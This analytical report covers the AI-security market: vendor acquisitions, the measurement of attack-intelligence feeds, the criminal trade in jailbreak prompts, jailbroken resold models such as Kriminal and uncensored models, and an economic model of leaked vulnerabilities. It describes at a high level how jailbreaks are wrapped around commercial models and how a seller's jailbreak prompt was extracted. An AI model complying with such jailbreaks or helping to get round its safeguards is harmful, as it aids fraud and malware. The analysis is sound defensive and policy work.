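Large security companies have bought many of the startups that test and protect AI systems. Forrester, a firm that advises technology buyers, counts eight such deals in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion (*Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*). Some of its prices are estimates, so where possible the table uses figures that the buyers reported to investors (Palo Alto Networks, 2025; CrowdStrike; Check Point; Zscaler). OpenAI and Promptfoo did not disclose their terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). The last price in the table comes from Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026).

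| Startup | Buyer | Date | Price | Basis | Forrester's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | About $500 million | Estimate | About $500 million |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | July 2025 | $634.5 million | Buyer's accounts | $650 million |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $222.7 million | Buyer's accounts | $260 million |
| SPLX | Zscaler | By October 2025 | $692.0 million together with Red Canary | Buyer's results | Not listed |
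| Lakera | Check Point | Late 2025 | About $190 million | Buyer's results | About $300 million |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | Undisclosed | | Not listed |
| Dreadnode and Fiddler AI | CrowdStrike | Announced November 2026 | $495 million for both | Press report | Not listed |

In all three cases where both figures exist, the buyer's is lower. Part of the gap may come from what people count as the price. Buyers often promise a startup's employees shares if they stay, and accountants treat much of this as future pay. Palo Alto issued $106.5 million of these awards to Protect AI's staff but counted only $27.1 million towards the price. Check Point also subtracted the cash Lakera held from its figure for that deal. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gave its higher figure as an estimate because the companies had not disclosed a price.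 Shares and cash may not explain the whole $110 million difference.

The accounts also give some idea of what the buyers thought they were getting. Palo Alto assigned $70.0 million, or 11 per cent of the price, to Protect AI's technology and $515.8 million to goodwill, the part of the price left after accountants have valued everything they can identify separately. CrowdStrike assigned $13.2 million (6 per cent) to Pangea's technology and $209.9 million to goodwill. Both companies attribute the goodwill mainly to the startups' staff and the gains they expect from combining the businesses.

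The accountants presumably counted the startups' attack collections as technology, if they valued them at all, so the collections were probably a small part of what the buyers paid for. This is only a rough guide, because CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology by estimating the royalties it would otherwise have to pay, and those are hard to estimate in such a young market.

Neither company assigned any value to the customer relationships of the startup it bought. In the same financial year, Palo Alto bought part of IBM's security business and valued the customer relationships at $464.0 million. Protect AI and Pangea probably had few established customers when they were sold.

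Forrester's explanation fits these accounts fairly well. The firm says the buyers wanted experts and a quick way into the market, and above all did not want to be the only big vendor with nothing to offer on AI security. The startups faced tight customer budgets and different rules in each country.

The buying continued in August 2026, when Fortinet bought Virtue AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026) and Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). CrowdStrike is seeking to buy Dreadnode and Fiddler for testing and monitoring AI agents (Otto, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, 2026).

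### When attack intelligence becomes a feature

After a takeover, a startup's tests and filters usually become part of a much larger product. CrowdStrike (2025) bought Pangea to extend its Falcon security platform to AI prompts and agents. Palo Alto Networks lists red teaming as one of five functions of Prisma AIRS, which also scans models and protects them in use. The company announced in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that annual subscriptions to Prisma AIRS had passed $100 million within four quarters of its general release. Outsiders can't tell how much of that money pays for attack tests, and customers who buy the whole package may not know either.

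The change helps companies that would never have signed a contract with a small startup, because they can get the tests from a supplier they already use. Check Point promised its customers immediate access to Lakera's product with "simple integration". But Forrester warned that integration takes time and advised customers to ask which features already work and whether they cost extra.

A customer unhappy with one part of a package will find it harder to cancel that part alone. The same company may also now sell both the guardrail and the test of the guardrail. If it discovers an attack that gets past its own guardrail, fixes the guardrail and adds the attack to its test, its own customers pass while users of a rival's guardrail fail. Even without any cheating, the score then partly measures how well the company's two products match. A customer can avoid this by testing one vendor's guardrail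 with another vendor's attacks.

Takeovers can also make an intermediary's findings less widely available. If a security vendor buys a startup that supplies several of its competitors, it may stop selling to them, or they may stop buying because the startup now belongs to a rival.

### A model developer that owns a test of its rivals

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a more direct conflict, because companies use Promptfoo to test models from OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its own testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

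TinyFish, a company newsletter, argued that developers had trusted Promptfoo because no one owned it. It objected that the tool's default grader was OpenAI's GPT-5 and that nobody had announced a barrier between the open-source project and OpenAI's commercial platform. Anyone who distrusts OpenAI, the new owner, can copy the code and develop it separately, but TinyFish thought bringing the contributors and corporate users along would be much harder.

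The companies say little will change for users. Promptfoo promised to keep its tools open source and to "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models", and OpenAI also committed to developing the open-source project. These promises allow people to keep using Promptfoo to test Anthropic's or Google's models, but don't guarantee that the tests will be equally demanding for every developer.

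Publishing the code makes crude favouritism risky, since anyone can inspect the attacks and the scoring rules. But OpenAI could gain an advantage without changing either, by training a new model on Promptfoo's latest attacks before making them public. Its model would then score well on tests that were still new to rival models. The advantage would not last long if the attacks were released soon afterwards, because rivals could train on them too.

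A customer's test results could also provide an advantage. A list of prompts that made a rival's model fail is AI attack intelligence about that rival, and neither promise covers who may see it. Customers who use a hosted version of any testing tool would benefit from a contract that specifies who may see their results.

NVIDIA, which owns garak, and Microsoft, which owns PyRIT, have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI because they also develop models. A buyer who worries about bias can run two tools with different owners on the same models and see whether the ranking changes. If OpenAI's models did much better in Promptfoo than in garak, the buyer would have good reason to look at the individual attacks, though the gap alone wouldn't prove bias.

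### What the Delft researchers found in two paid feeds

Most of what researchers know about judging paid feeds comes from ordinary threat intelligence. Threat intelligence feeds list indicators, or traces of known attackers, such as a server's address, a web domain or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020), led from Delft University of Technology, was the first empirical assessment of the services that market leaders sell.

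The vendors' licences forbid customers to share the data with researchers, so one member of the team became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two of the leading vendors. The intern analysed the data on site and gave the rest of the team only aggregate results. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and contained 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators.

Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attackers, but their lists had little in common. On average they shared 2.8 per cent of the server addresses for each attacker, 4.0 per cent of the domains and 2.5 per cent of the file fingerprints. The highest overlap for a single attacker was 21 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of the paid indicators appeared in any of four free feeds.

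For five months of 2018, the researchers compared the two feeds as a whole. Vendor 2 also had 13.0 per cent of vendor 1's indicators, while vendor 1 had only 1.3 per cent of vendor 2's. The two percentages differ because vendor 2's list was about ten times as long. They can also serve as a rough estimate of coverage, the share of all relevant indicators that a feed contains. If vendors $A$ and $B$ find indicators independently, $A$'s list is a fair sample on which to test $B$:

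$$\text{coverage of } B \approx \frac{\text{indicators in both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{indicators in } A}$$

This gives an estimated coverage of about 13 per cent for vendor 2 and 1.3 per cent for vendor 1. The true figures could be quite different. Coverage looks lower than it is when vendors see different attacks because their customers are in different places, and higher than it is when vendors read the same public blogs. Bouwman and colleagues conclude only that the small overlap raises questions about coverage.

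When both vendors did list an indicator, one was usually more than a month behind the other. This result rests on only 44 indicators, 16 listed first by one vendor and 28 by the other. The comparison with free feeds used just 13 cases, too few to show whether paying customers get earlier warning.

The researchers collected 38 prices from public price lists and vendors' quotes. Vendors with their own intelligence charged about $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and platforms that mostly combine other people's data charged $30,000 to $100,000. No vendor published prices on its website. One customer had negotiated a quote down to a tenth of the original, so the list prices may be a poor guide to what customers pay.

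An earlier study, *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019), found similar problems in cheaper feeds. It defined measures for comparing feeds, applied them to a broad range of public and commercial sources, and found significant limitations in using the data for its intended purpose. Bouwman and colleagues point out that the two paid services in that study cost only $1,000 to $10,000 a year and mostly repackaged free or cheap data. A vendor could have replied that customers who paid more got something better, but after the Delft study it would need evidence for that claim.

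### What customers valued

The Delft team also interviewed 14 security professionals whose organisations paid for threat intelligence. Eleven worked in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Only three of the 14 mentioned price as a factor. All 14 valued context that helped them understand an alert, and 11 wanted data clean enough to feed straight into automated systems.

Customers generally preferred small, selective feeds because these gave their analysts fewer false alarms to check. The head of security at an internet provider complained that one commercial source had "a negative value" because it wasted his team's time. Half the interviewees mentioned coverage, but they meant whether a feed dealt with threats to their own organisation. They worried much less about attacks it might have missed. Bouwman and colleagues conclude that customers were trying to save analysts' time, their scarcest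 resource, more than to detect as many threats as possible.

Choosing a feed for its low number of false alarms is sensible up to a point, because an analyst who spends the day on false alarms has no time for a real attack. But customers notice a false alarm within minutes and may never learn about an attack the feed missed. Those who judge a feed by daily experience therefore tend to overrate one that raises few alarms.

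Only six of the 14 had defined any criteria for judging a feed. A research manager described his organisation's method as "Just a feeling of the analysts". One bank tested four vendors by asking what they knew about an advanced attacker it had already studied on its own network. One had nothing, another was wrong and two were right. The bank repeated the exercise a few times and then chose the two vendors that had been right.

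Customers without such a test tend to rely on reputation, and may take a high price as a sign of quality. Bouwman and colleagues compare this to a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. They also cite Ian Grigg's "market for silver bullets", in which the sellers don't know either. Grigg's version seems closer to attack intelligence, because sellers can't know how many attacks they have missed.

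The study is limited to two vendors, seen through a single customer who subscribed to only some of their topics, and its data are at least eight years old. The interviewees all worked for organisations that were still paying, so the interviews excluded people who had given up on paid intelligence.

### Could a buyer measure an AI feed?

It is easiest to measure false alarms. A company can run a feed's signatures on its own past traffic and read the prompts they flag. It needs a large sample, because if a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless prompts, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that

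$$\text{false-alarm rate} < \frac{3}{n}$$

To confirm the rate of one in 11,000 from the earlier chatbot example, the company would need to test about 33,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. A busy chatbot receives that many quickly, but 0DIN's published benchmark contains only 100.

The company can partly measure freshness by rerunning each attack on its own model every week and counting how many still work. Customers of ordinary feeds have no such simple test, since they can't easily tell whether a criminal still controls a particular server. Measuring how early a warning arrived is harder. The company can compare the delivery date with the date the attack became public, but many attacks never become public.

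Even a quick warning may protect other customers for less time than it would in ordinary security, because someone whose jailbreak gets caught can often just reword it. Vincenzo Iozzo of CrowdStrike, quoted by Bouwman and colleagues, argued that conventional attackers caught on one machine have to abandon all their servers and tools.

Coverage remains the hardest to measure, and the Delft method would need changing. The researchers were able to look for identical server addresses in both feeds, but two people who discover the same jailbreak will probably write it differently, so exact matching would show almost no overlap between two feeds that described the same techniques. An alternative is to build signatures from one feed and count how many of the other feed's attacks they catch. A low count would suggest the second feed contains something new, although it could also mean the signatures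 were too narrow.

The real overlap between feeds may well be higher for jailbreaks than in the Delft study. 0DIN has detailed rules for splitting a bounty among people who report the same flaw within a week, so independent finders evidently find the same attacks. If several feeds buy from the same pool of finders, a second subscription could add fairly little.

The bank's test also works for AI. A company that has recorded attacks on its own chatbot can keep them secret and see which sellers' products recognise them. But sending the attacks to a seller's hosted filter reveals them to the seller, so the buyer faces the problem that Arrow described for sellers. To keep the attacks secret, the company would have to run the filter on its own machines or ask about the attacks in general terms.

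It is unclear whether anyone has independently compared AI attack intelligence feeds. Agent Security Index compared testing tools but relied largely on the makers' own pages. 0DIN itself ran the published benchmark of its classifier.

A good comparison might follow at least two feeds for six months. The researchers would collect about 300 new attacks from sources unconnected to the sellers, such as contests and companies' own logs. Reviewers who did not know where each attack came from would group them by technique. A feed's coverage would be the share of these attacks whose technique it had already delivered, with a margin of error of at most about six percentage points if the sample was fair. To measure freshness, the researchers would record every delivery date and rerun every attack weekly on the same models. To compare false alarms, they would adjust each feed's signatures to catch the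 same share of attacks, then count how many of a million ordinary prompts each feed flagged. They should also time analysts working through the alerts, since the Delft customers cared most about analysts' time. The sellers' licences would have to permit all this, or the researchers would have to get access through another internship.

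## The criminal market for jailbreaks and unrestricted AI

Criminals who want an AI model's help with fraud or malware can buy four kinds of products. They can buy a jailbreak prompt to use on their own account, subscribe to a service that resells a commercial model with a jailbreak already applied, buy access to a stolen account that somebody else pays for, or rent an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. These buyers, like the companies that subscribe to legal feeds, find it hard to judge quality, but unlike those companies, they can't sue a seller who cheats them.

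### What the four goods cost

Prompts are probably the cheapest of the four, though few prices are public. The Russian security company Kaspersky counted 249 offers to sell or pass on sets of jailbreak prompts in 2023. In June 2026 a member of a criminal forum said that Telegram channels and bots were selling prompts cheaply, according to ZeroFox's *Flash Report*. ZeroFox also found a seller who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model but advertised no prices. Sellers also compete with people who give prompts away. Another forum member claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within a day of its release, and posted the complete jailbreak with explanations.

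The best-documented reseller of a jailbroken model is Kriminal, a website that anyone could find through Google. ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, examined the site's code for *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026. It found that Kriminal passed its customers' questions to xAI's model Grok with a jailbreak attached. Kriminal's chatbot also named Grok when ThreatDown asked what it ran on. The code mentions Anthropic's Claude too, but Todd points out in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that nothing else confirms Kriminal had access to it.

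Kriminal claimed on its home page more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At its pay-as-you-go price of ten cents per message, those messages would have brought in $1,840. Subscribers may pay for messages they never send, and Kriminal may have made the numbers up, but even the figures it advertised are those of a small business.

Another seller, who uses the name Trim, offered automated penetration testing. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on research into Trim by the security company Cato Networks. Trim combined a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 with a second AI model and 14 ordinary scanning tools, and promised customers a report on any website's weaknesses in under ten minutes. Trim claimed to have built the product with a $4 access key, which lets software use a paid account, from an unofficial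 reseller on Telegram.

Some criminals sell stolen access to AI models. Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe one such operation in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Their company, Pillar Security, observed it by putting decoy AI systems on the internet. Bots searched for AI systems that companies had left unprotected. A few hours later, computers linked to a marketplace tested what the bots had found, and the marketplace sold discounted access to models from more than 30 providers. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, but that number overstates the marketplace's activity. By late January, 60 per cent of the attack traffic came from a separate group that seemed to be looking for ways into companies' internal networks.

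A stolen account doesn't stop the model from refusing requests, so a buyer who wants forbidden answers still needs a jailbreak. Many buyers, however, may only want cheap access to AI.

The fourth good goes back to WormGPT, a subscription service that appeared in June 2023 and ran on an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Its developer closed it within months, but others reused the name and charged up to €100 a month, according to The Record. A more recent example is Luciferus, which the security company Sophos found on a criminal forum in August 2026. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have its own model, while Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

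Luciferus advertised three price levels on the forum and offered each for about 37 per cent less on its own website. Sophos did not explain the difference. Because the gap was similar at every level, it suggests a deliberate discount or a currency conversion more than carelessness.

| Good | Seller | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | Telegram channels and bots | June 2026 | "Low-cost", no figures |
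| Resold jailbroken model | Kriminal | August 2026 | $12.99 to $99 a month |
| Unofficial Claude access key | Telegram reseller | By June 2026 | $4 |
| Stolen access | Marketplace found by Pillar | December 2025 to January 2026 | 40 to 60 per cent off |
| Service on an open-weight model | Successors to WormGPT | 2025 | €60 to €100 a month, or €550 a year |
| Service on an open-weight model (probably) | Luciferus | September 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to $47.14 on its website |

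Prices for other services vary even more. Antipov's *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (2026) lists MessiahGPT at $8 a month. *Dark AI* (2026), a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, found subscriptions to uncensored models from $6 to $990 a month.

### Why sellers moved from prompts to services

Someone who sells a jailbreak prompt hands over the whole product. The first customer can post it on a forum or resell it for less, and the seller has no contract to enforce. If the model's provider then trains the model to refuse the prompt, the seller can no longer sell it and has to deal with angry customers.

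A service avoids much of this. The prompt stays on the seller's computers, and customers see only the model's replies. If the provider blocks one jailbreak, the seller can switch to another, and customers may never notice. Customers also pay every month, so the seller earns more from a working jailbreak than from selling it once.

On 31 March 2026, a forum member called Trim posted a free tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six methods for getting round Claude's refusals. By 21 June, Trim had returned with a product built on those methods. The tutorial probably worked as advertising, because another member had confirmed the methods in a detailed reply, and such endorsements are among the best ways for an anonymous seller to earn trust.

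No provider can patch an open-weight model or close the seller's account, so Sophos expects services built on one to last longer than jailbroken versions of ChatGPT or Claude. But Positive Technologies, another Russian security company, estimates that open-weight models are 5 to 13 months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. BI.ZONE found that about 70 per cent of the uncensored models on offer were open-weight models that someone had trained further. The rest were public models with a jailbreak prompt built in.

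Sellers can't always keep their prompts secret. When ThreatDown asked Kriminal for its instructions, the chatbot returned them in full, including the jailbreak, and a competitor could have got them the same way. Sellers probably gain less from secrecy than from being able to replace a jailbreak and from having customers who would rather pay than look for one themselves.

It is hard to say how far the shift has gone because no one seems to have counted prompts and services in the same way over several years. WormGPT subscriptions were already on sale in the year of Kaspersky's count, so services did not simply replace prompts. BI.ZONE's study of more than 7,400 AI-related posts on criminal forums found that 77 per cent were about bypassing the restrictions on public models and 22 per cent were about uncensored models. But forum members often share jailbreaks for free, so the posts are a less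 reliable guide to what criminals buy than to what they discuss.

### Fraud among criminal sellers

Many buyers don't get what they paid for. In December 2026 Positive Technologies and ITMO University reported that criminals were selling ordinary language models as special hacking AI for $60 to $700. Ordinary subscriptions cost $20 to $50 a month, according to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026).

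*Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (Antipov, 2026) describes one such service, whose leaked source code researchers had obtained. The service ran on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. The seller had advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed. Customers got summaries of public security articles. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid.

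Akerlof's "market for lemons" explains how fraud like this can drive out better sellers. Suppose a genuine hacking assistant is worth $60 a month to a criminal and costs the seller $40 a month to run. A fake is worth $10 and costs almost nothing. If a share $q$ of the services on offer are genuine and buyers can't tell which, the most a sensible buyer will pay is

$$60q + 10(1-q) = 10 + 50q$$

If half the services are genuine, the price is $35. Genuine sellers then lose $5 a month on each customer and eventually quit, which lowers $q$ and pushes the price down further. They can cover their costs only if at least 60 per cent of the services are genuine. Otherwise, only fakes remain, priced at $10.

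There is some evidence that fraud drives buyers out of this market, as in Akerlof's model. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes several people who tried to buy access to a model called FraudGPT and lost their money to its seller. Talos says that this kind of fraud and the cost of running uncensored models led many criminals to jailbreak mainstream models instead.

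However, fakes at $60 to $700 don't fit Akerlof's theory well. It assumes that buyers know how common fakes are and offer less because of it. Someone who pays $700 for a Mistral model that anyone can download for free probably doesn't suspect a fake. The fakes Positive Technologies found look more like ordinary fraud against beginners, at least at the upper end of the price range.

Services can also let customers try the product without being able to copy it, which prompt sellers cannot do. Kriminal had a free plan, and Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers. Only 5 per cent of the fake service's registered users paid, possibly because most people tried it and were disappointed. But honest companies with free versions also often find that only a few per cent of users pay.

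Sellers sometimes lie about where a model comes from but still deliver something useful. Kriminal's advertising falsely claimed that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". Its customers got answers from Grok, which was probably a much better model than Kriminal's operators could have trained. Sophos asked the cheapest tier of Luciferus for simple malware and received code, although the researchers did not run it.

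BI.ZONE tested the output of the most popular uncensored models. The best scripts were well organised but had broken parts, and the worst did not run at all. BI.ZONE concluded in June 2026 that these models could speed up an experienced criminal's work but could not make up for a beginner's lack of skill. Open-weight models are improving fast enough that this result may already be out of date.

### Account bans and Microsoft's lawsuit

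A provider can close a reseller's account once it discovers the reseller, and OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. A ban interrupts the service, but a reseller who can replace a key for $4 won't be offline for long. A cheap key may have little credit on it, though, so a reseller with many customers would need a steady supply of keys.

Kriminal runs mainly on Grok and broke its terms by jailbreaking the model and reselling its output. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that the terms forbid both. When the article appeared on 19 August, no action against Kriminal's accounts had been publicly reported.

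ThreatDown argues that services of this kind are hard to shut down because each supplier sees only a small part of the business, such as the hosting company seeing traffic or the payment company seeing a cryptocurrency transfer. Removing the whole site would take about a dozen separate complaints. This seems to underestimate what xAI could do. Grok handled nearly all of Kriminal's chats, so xAI could have stopped most of the service by itself, at least until the operators opened new accounts or switched models.

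In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court. The case became public in January 2025, after the court had let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) identified four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and the rest used them to make forbidden images.

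Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed its safeguards and generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Three of the users apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules, and may only have wanted to use the service at customers' expense.

The complaint brings claims under federal laws against hacking, bypassing copyright protections, trademark abuse and organised crime, and two claims under Virginia law. It centres on a break-in with stolen keys, so it is a limited precedent for the rest of the market. A reseller who pays for its own account has broken the provider's terms but has not stolen a key. Someone who sells only a prompt may never have touched the provider's computers. Prosecutors might instead charge either of them with helping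 customers commit crimes.

Microsoft says the lawsuit had a strong deterrent effect. Suspected members of the group wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft was preparing to refer people to the police in several countries, but it did not report any arrests. But a year after Microsoft filed the suit, Pillar found a marketplace openly selling stolen access.

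Providers can do much less about a service like Luciferus, which has no account for them to close. Publicity can push a seller who fears attention to shut down. WormGPT's developer blamed press attention for the decision to close the service in 2023, but Unit 42 notes that by then WormGPT had established a brand and a business model for others to copy.

### Advertisements and sales

Most figures on this market come from companies that sell protection against it, and alarming numbers help them find customers. Some of their findings go against that interest, which makes those findings more credible. BI.ZONE and Positive Technologies both reported that much of what criminals buy works badly. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that only a limited number of criminals have added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people, despite all the advertisements.

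Advertisements are also a poor measure of sales. One seller can post the same offer on ten forums, and some offers may never lead to a sale. Kaspersky's 249 offers could therefore represent many sales or very few. The leaked code that Positive Technologies studied is more informative because it shows how many people paid, but it covers only one service, which was fraudulent.

ThreatDown found 6,644 models with labels such as "uncensored" on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Together they had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. This shows that models without refusals are easy to get, but it is a poor measure of how many criminals use them, because automated systems may download the same model repeatedly and many people want an unfiltered model for fiction or research.

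### No known case of a leaked commercial feed

None of these cases traces a criminal tool to a leaked commercial feed. The closest is Trim's product, which reportedly used a leaked copy of Claude Fable 5's system prompt, but there is no evidence that the copy came from 0DIN's library of such prompts. The forum member ZeroFox described claimed to have extracted the same prompt by 10 June, eleven days before Trim advertised the product, so the copy could easily have come from the forums.

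Older evidence also suggests that criminals mostly use public material. Sophos found in 2023, according to Cyber Security News, that the jailbreaks on criminal forums were already circulating on public websites, and it saw little sign that criminals were developing new ones.

Still, investigators could easily miss a leak, because jailbreaks are hard to trace and researchers who take apart a criminal tool usually can't see what the paid feeds contain. An intermediary could make tracing easier by wording each jailbreak slightly differently for each subscriber, so that a copy found in a criminal tool would point to the customer it came from.

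## What economic theory says about selling warnings only to subscribers

An intermediary might gain if someone leaked its attack collection, even though it would look like the victim. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) models a firm like iDefense that buys software flaws and warns only its subscribers. In the model, the firm earns far more if criminals also get the flaws, because people pay more for warnings when going without them is dangerous. Users then almost always end up worse off than if nobody paid for flaws. This shows that a firm has an incentive to leak, but it isn't evidence that any firm, in software or in AI, has done so.

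### The people in the model

The model has one program with one flaw, which a finder and a hacker both look for. If the hacker finds it first, he attacks every user, including the firm's subscribers. If the finder finds it first, she sells it to the firm for a bounty $b$. The firm then warns its subscribers, who have each paid a fee $f$ and can now protect themselves completely.

Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack. A user of type $\theta$ loses $\theta^2$, and types are spread evenly between 0 and a top value $\Theta$. Squaring the type means that many users lose a little and a few lose a lot. If $\Theta$ is 7, the largest loss is 49 and the average loss is 16.3, in arbitrary units.

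Kannan and Telang compare the firm with a public body like CERT, the American computer emergency response team that has long collected reports of flaws. CERT pays finders nothing and warns everyone for free, so it hears only about flaws that people find without being paid to look.

### Who subscribes and what they pay

Let $S$ be the chance that a subscription saves a user from an attack. A user subscribes if the expected saving, $S\theta^2$, is more than the fee. If $x$ is the type who is just indifferent, the fee must be $Sx^2$, and everyone above $x$ subscribes. The firm's revenue, averaged over all users, is

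$$S x^2\left(1-\frac{x}{\Theta}\right)$$

which is highest at $x = 2\Theta/3$. So the firm serves the third of users with the most to lose and prices out the rest, whatever the value of $S$. It charges $4S\Theta^2/9$ and takes in $4S\Theta^2/27$ per user. Both amounts rise in proportion to $S$, so anything that makes it more dangerous not to subscribe makes the firm richer.

### How the bounty changes the search

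Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the finder discovers the flaw at some point in the program's life, and $\beta$ the same chance for the hacker. If both discover it, each is first half the time. The chances that the finder is first ($R$) and that the hacker is first ($H$) are therefore

$$R = \alpha\left(1-\frac{\beta}{2}\right), \qquad H = \beta\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)$$

Searching costs the finder $M\alpha^2$ and the hacker $M\beta^2$. The finder earns the bounty if she is first. The hacker earns $\theta$ from each user he attacks, or $\Theta/2$ on average. When each searches as hard as is worthwhile given what the other does,

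$$\alpha = \frac{b\,(1-\beta/2)}{2M}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\Theta\,(1-\alpha/2)}{4M}$$

A higher bounty makes the finder search harder. The hacker is then less likely to find the flaw first, so he searches less. This is the main benefit of paying for flaws, and it protects nonsubscribers as well as subscribers.

The hacker also profits from any flaws the firm leaks, but in the model this doesn't affect how hard he searches. A real hacker who expected regular leaks might wait for them instead of searching.

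### A worked example

Kannan and Telang plot how much effort the finder and the hacker each put into searching, using a search cost $M$ of 24 and a top user type of 7. They assume that neither can find the flaw without effort. If nobody pays a bounty, the finder doesn't search, and the hacker has a 7/96 chance, or about 7.3 per cent, of finding the flaw. The average user loses 16.3 if the hacker finds it, so the expected loss is 1.19.

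Now suppose a firm buys the flaw, warns its subscribers and then leaks it. Every flaw the finder sells becomes an attack on non-subscribers, so a subscription saves its owner whenever the finder is first, and $S = R$. The firm's profit is its revenue minus the bounties:

$$R\left(\frac{4\Theta^2}{27} - b\right) = R\,(7.26 - b)$$

Since $R$ rises almost in proportion to the bounty, the best bounty is about half of 7.26. The exact figure is 3.63, and the fee is 1.54.

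The bounty discourages the hacker, whose chance of finding the flaw first falls from 7.3 to 6.8 per cent. But the finder now has a 7.0 per cent chance of finding it first, and those flaws also leak to the hacker, so a non-subscriber's chance of being attacked nearly doubles, to 13.8 per cent. The average user's total loss rises to 1.96, made up of 1.11 from flaws the hacker found first, 0.34 from leaked ones and 0.51 in fees. If we treat the fees as a transfer from users to the firm and count the bounties instead, the loss is still 1.70.

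Even the user with the most to lose would be better off without the firm. With no market, that user expects to lose 3.57. With the leaking firm, the expected loss from attacks falls to 3.32, but the fee brings the total to 4.85.

The table compares this firm with the alternatives. Kannan and Telang give the formulas, and the figures follow from them.

| Who handles the flaw | Bounty | Fee | Hacker is first | Users' loss, including fees | Firm's profit |
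|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays for flaws | 0 | 0 | 7.3% | 1.191 | None |
| Firm that leaks | 3.63 | 1.54 | 6.8% | 1.958 | 0.256 |
| Firm that doesn't leak | 0.14 | 0.002 | 7.3% | 1.189 | 0.0004 |
| Publicly funded buyer | 0.61 | 0 | 7.2% | 1.176 | None |

### Why leaking pays, and what happens if the law forbids it

When the firm keeps the flaw secret, a non-subscriber suffers only if the hacker later finds it independently. The chance that the finder is first and the hacker second is $\alpha\beta/2$. At the leaking firm's bounty of 3.63, this chance is about 0.25 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent when the firm leaks. The fee would have to drop from 1.54 to 0.06, far too little to cover the bounties. An honest firm therefore cuts its bounty to 0.14 and earns about 1/700 as much as the leaking firm.

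The leaking firm also pays finders far more than anyone else in the table. Finders may like that, but they can't tell from a high bounty what the buyer will do with the flaw.

Users do slightly better with the honest firm than with no market, and Kannan and Telang prove that this always holds when nobody finds flaws without effort. The result reverses once effortless discovery is common enough, because the public body shares volunteers' findings with everyone, while the firm sells them to a third of users. In the worked example, the reversal occurs when each searcher's chance of finding the flaw without effort exceeds about 0.26 per cent.

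The leaking firm does worse than no market for every range of losses if $M$ is above about 4.27. When searching is cheaper than that, a bounty can discourage the hacker enough to make up for the leaks, but only for some ranges of losses and only while free discovery is rare. This exception is why Kannan and Telang write "almost always".

In the model, nobody ever fixes the program, so non-subscribers stay exposed permanently. Real intermediaries such as iDefense reported flaws to the software's maker, and everyone eventually got a patch. The model therefore understates how much such firms help non-subscribers. But a patch also reduces the value of a subscription, which makes the honest firm's finances even worse.

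Sutton and Nagle, who both worked at iDefense, give some support for this in *Emerging Economic Models for Vulnerability Research*. They write that neither iDefense's buying programme nor TippingPoint's had its own revenue stream, and that the purchased flaws made the firms' other products more attractive.

### A publicly funded buyer

Kannan and Telang would prefer a body like CERT to pay bounties and still warn everyone for free. In the worked example, it would pay 0.61, and users' losses would fall to 1.176, or 1.184 including the cost of the bounties. It should pay only if the chance of free discovery is below about 2.9 per cent, and otherwise rely on volunteers.

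Kannan and Telang prove that, below the threshold, the public buyer does better than both the unpaid public body and the honest firm. The proof is less impressive than it sounds, because they define the public buyer as one that chooses the bounty and fee that minimise total losses. A real agency might set the wrong bounty or react slowly. They also acknowledge that taxpayers who don't use the software would have to help fund the buyer.

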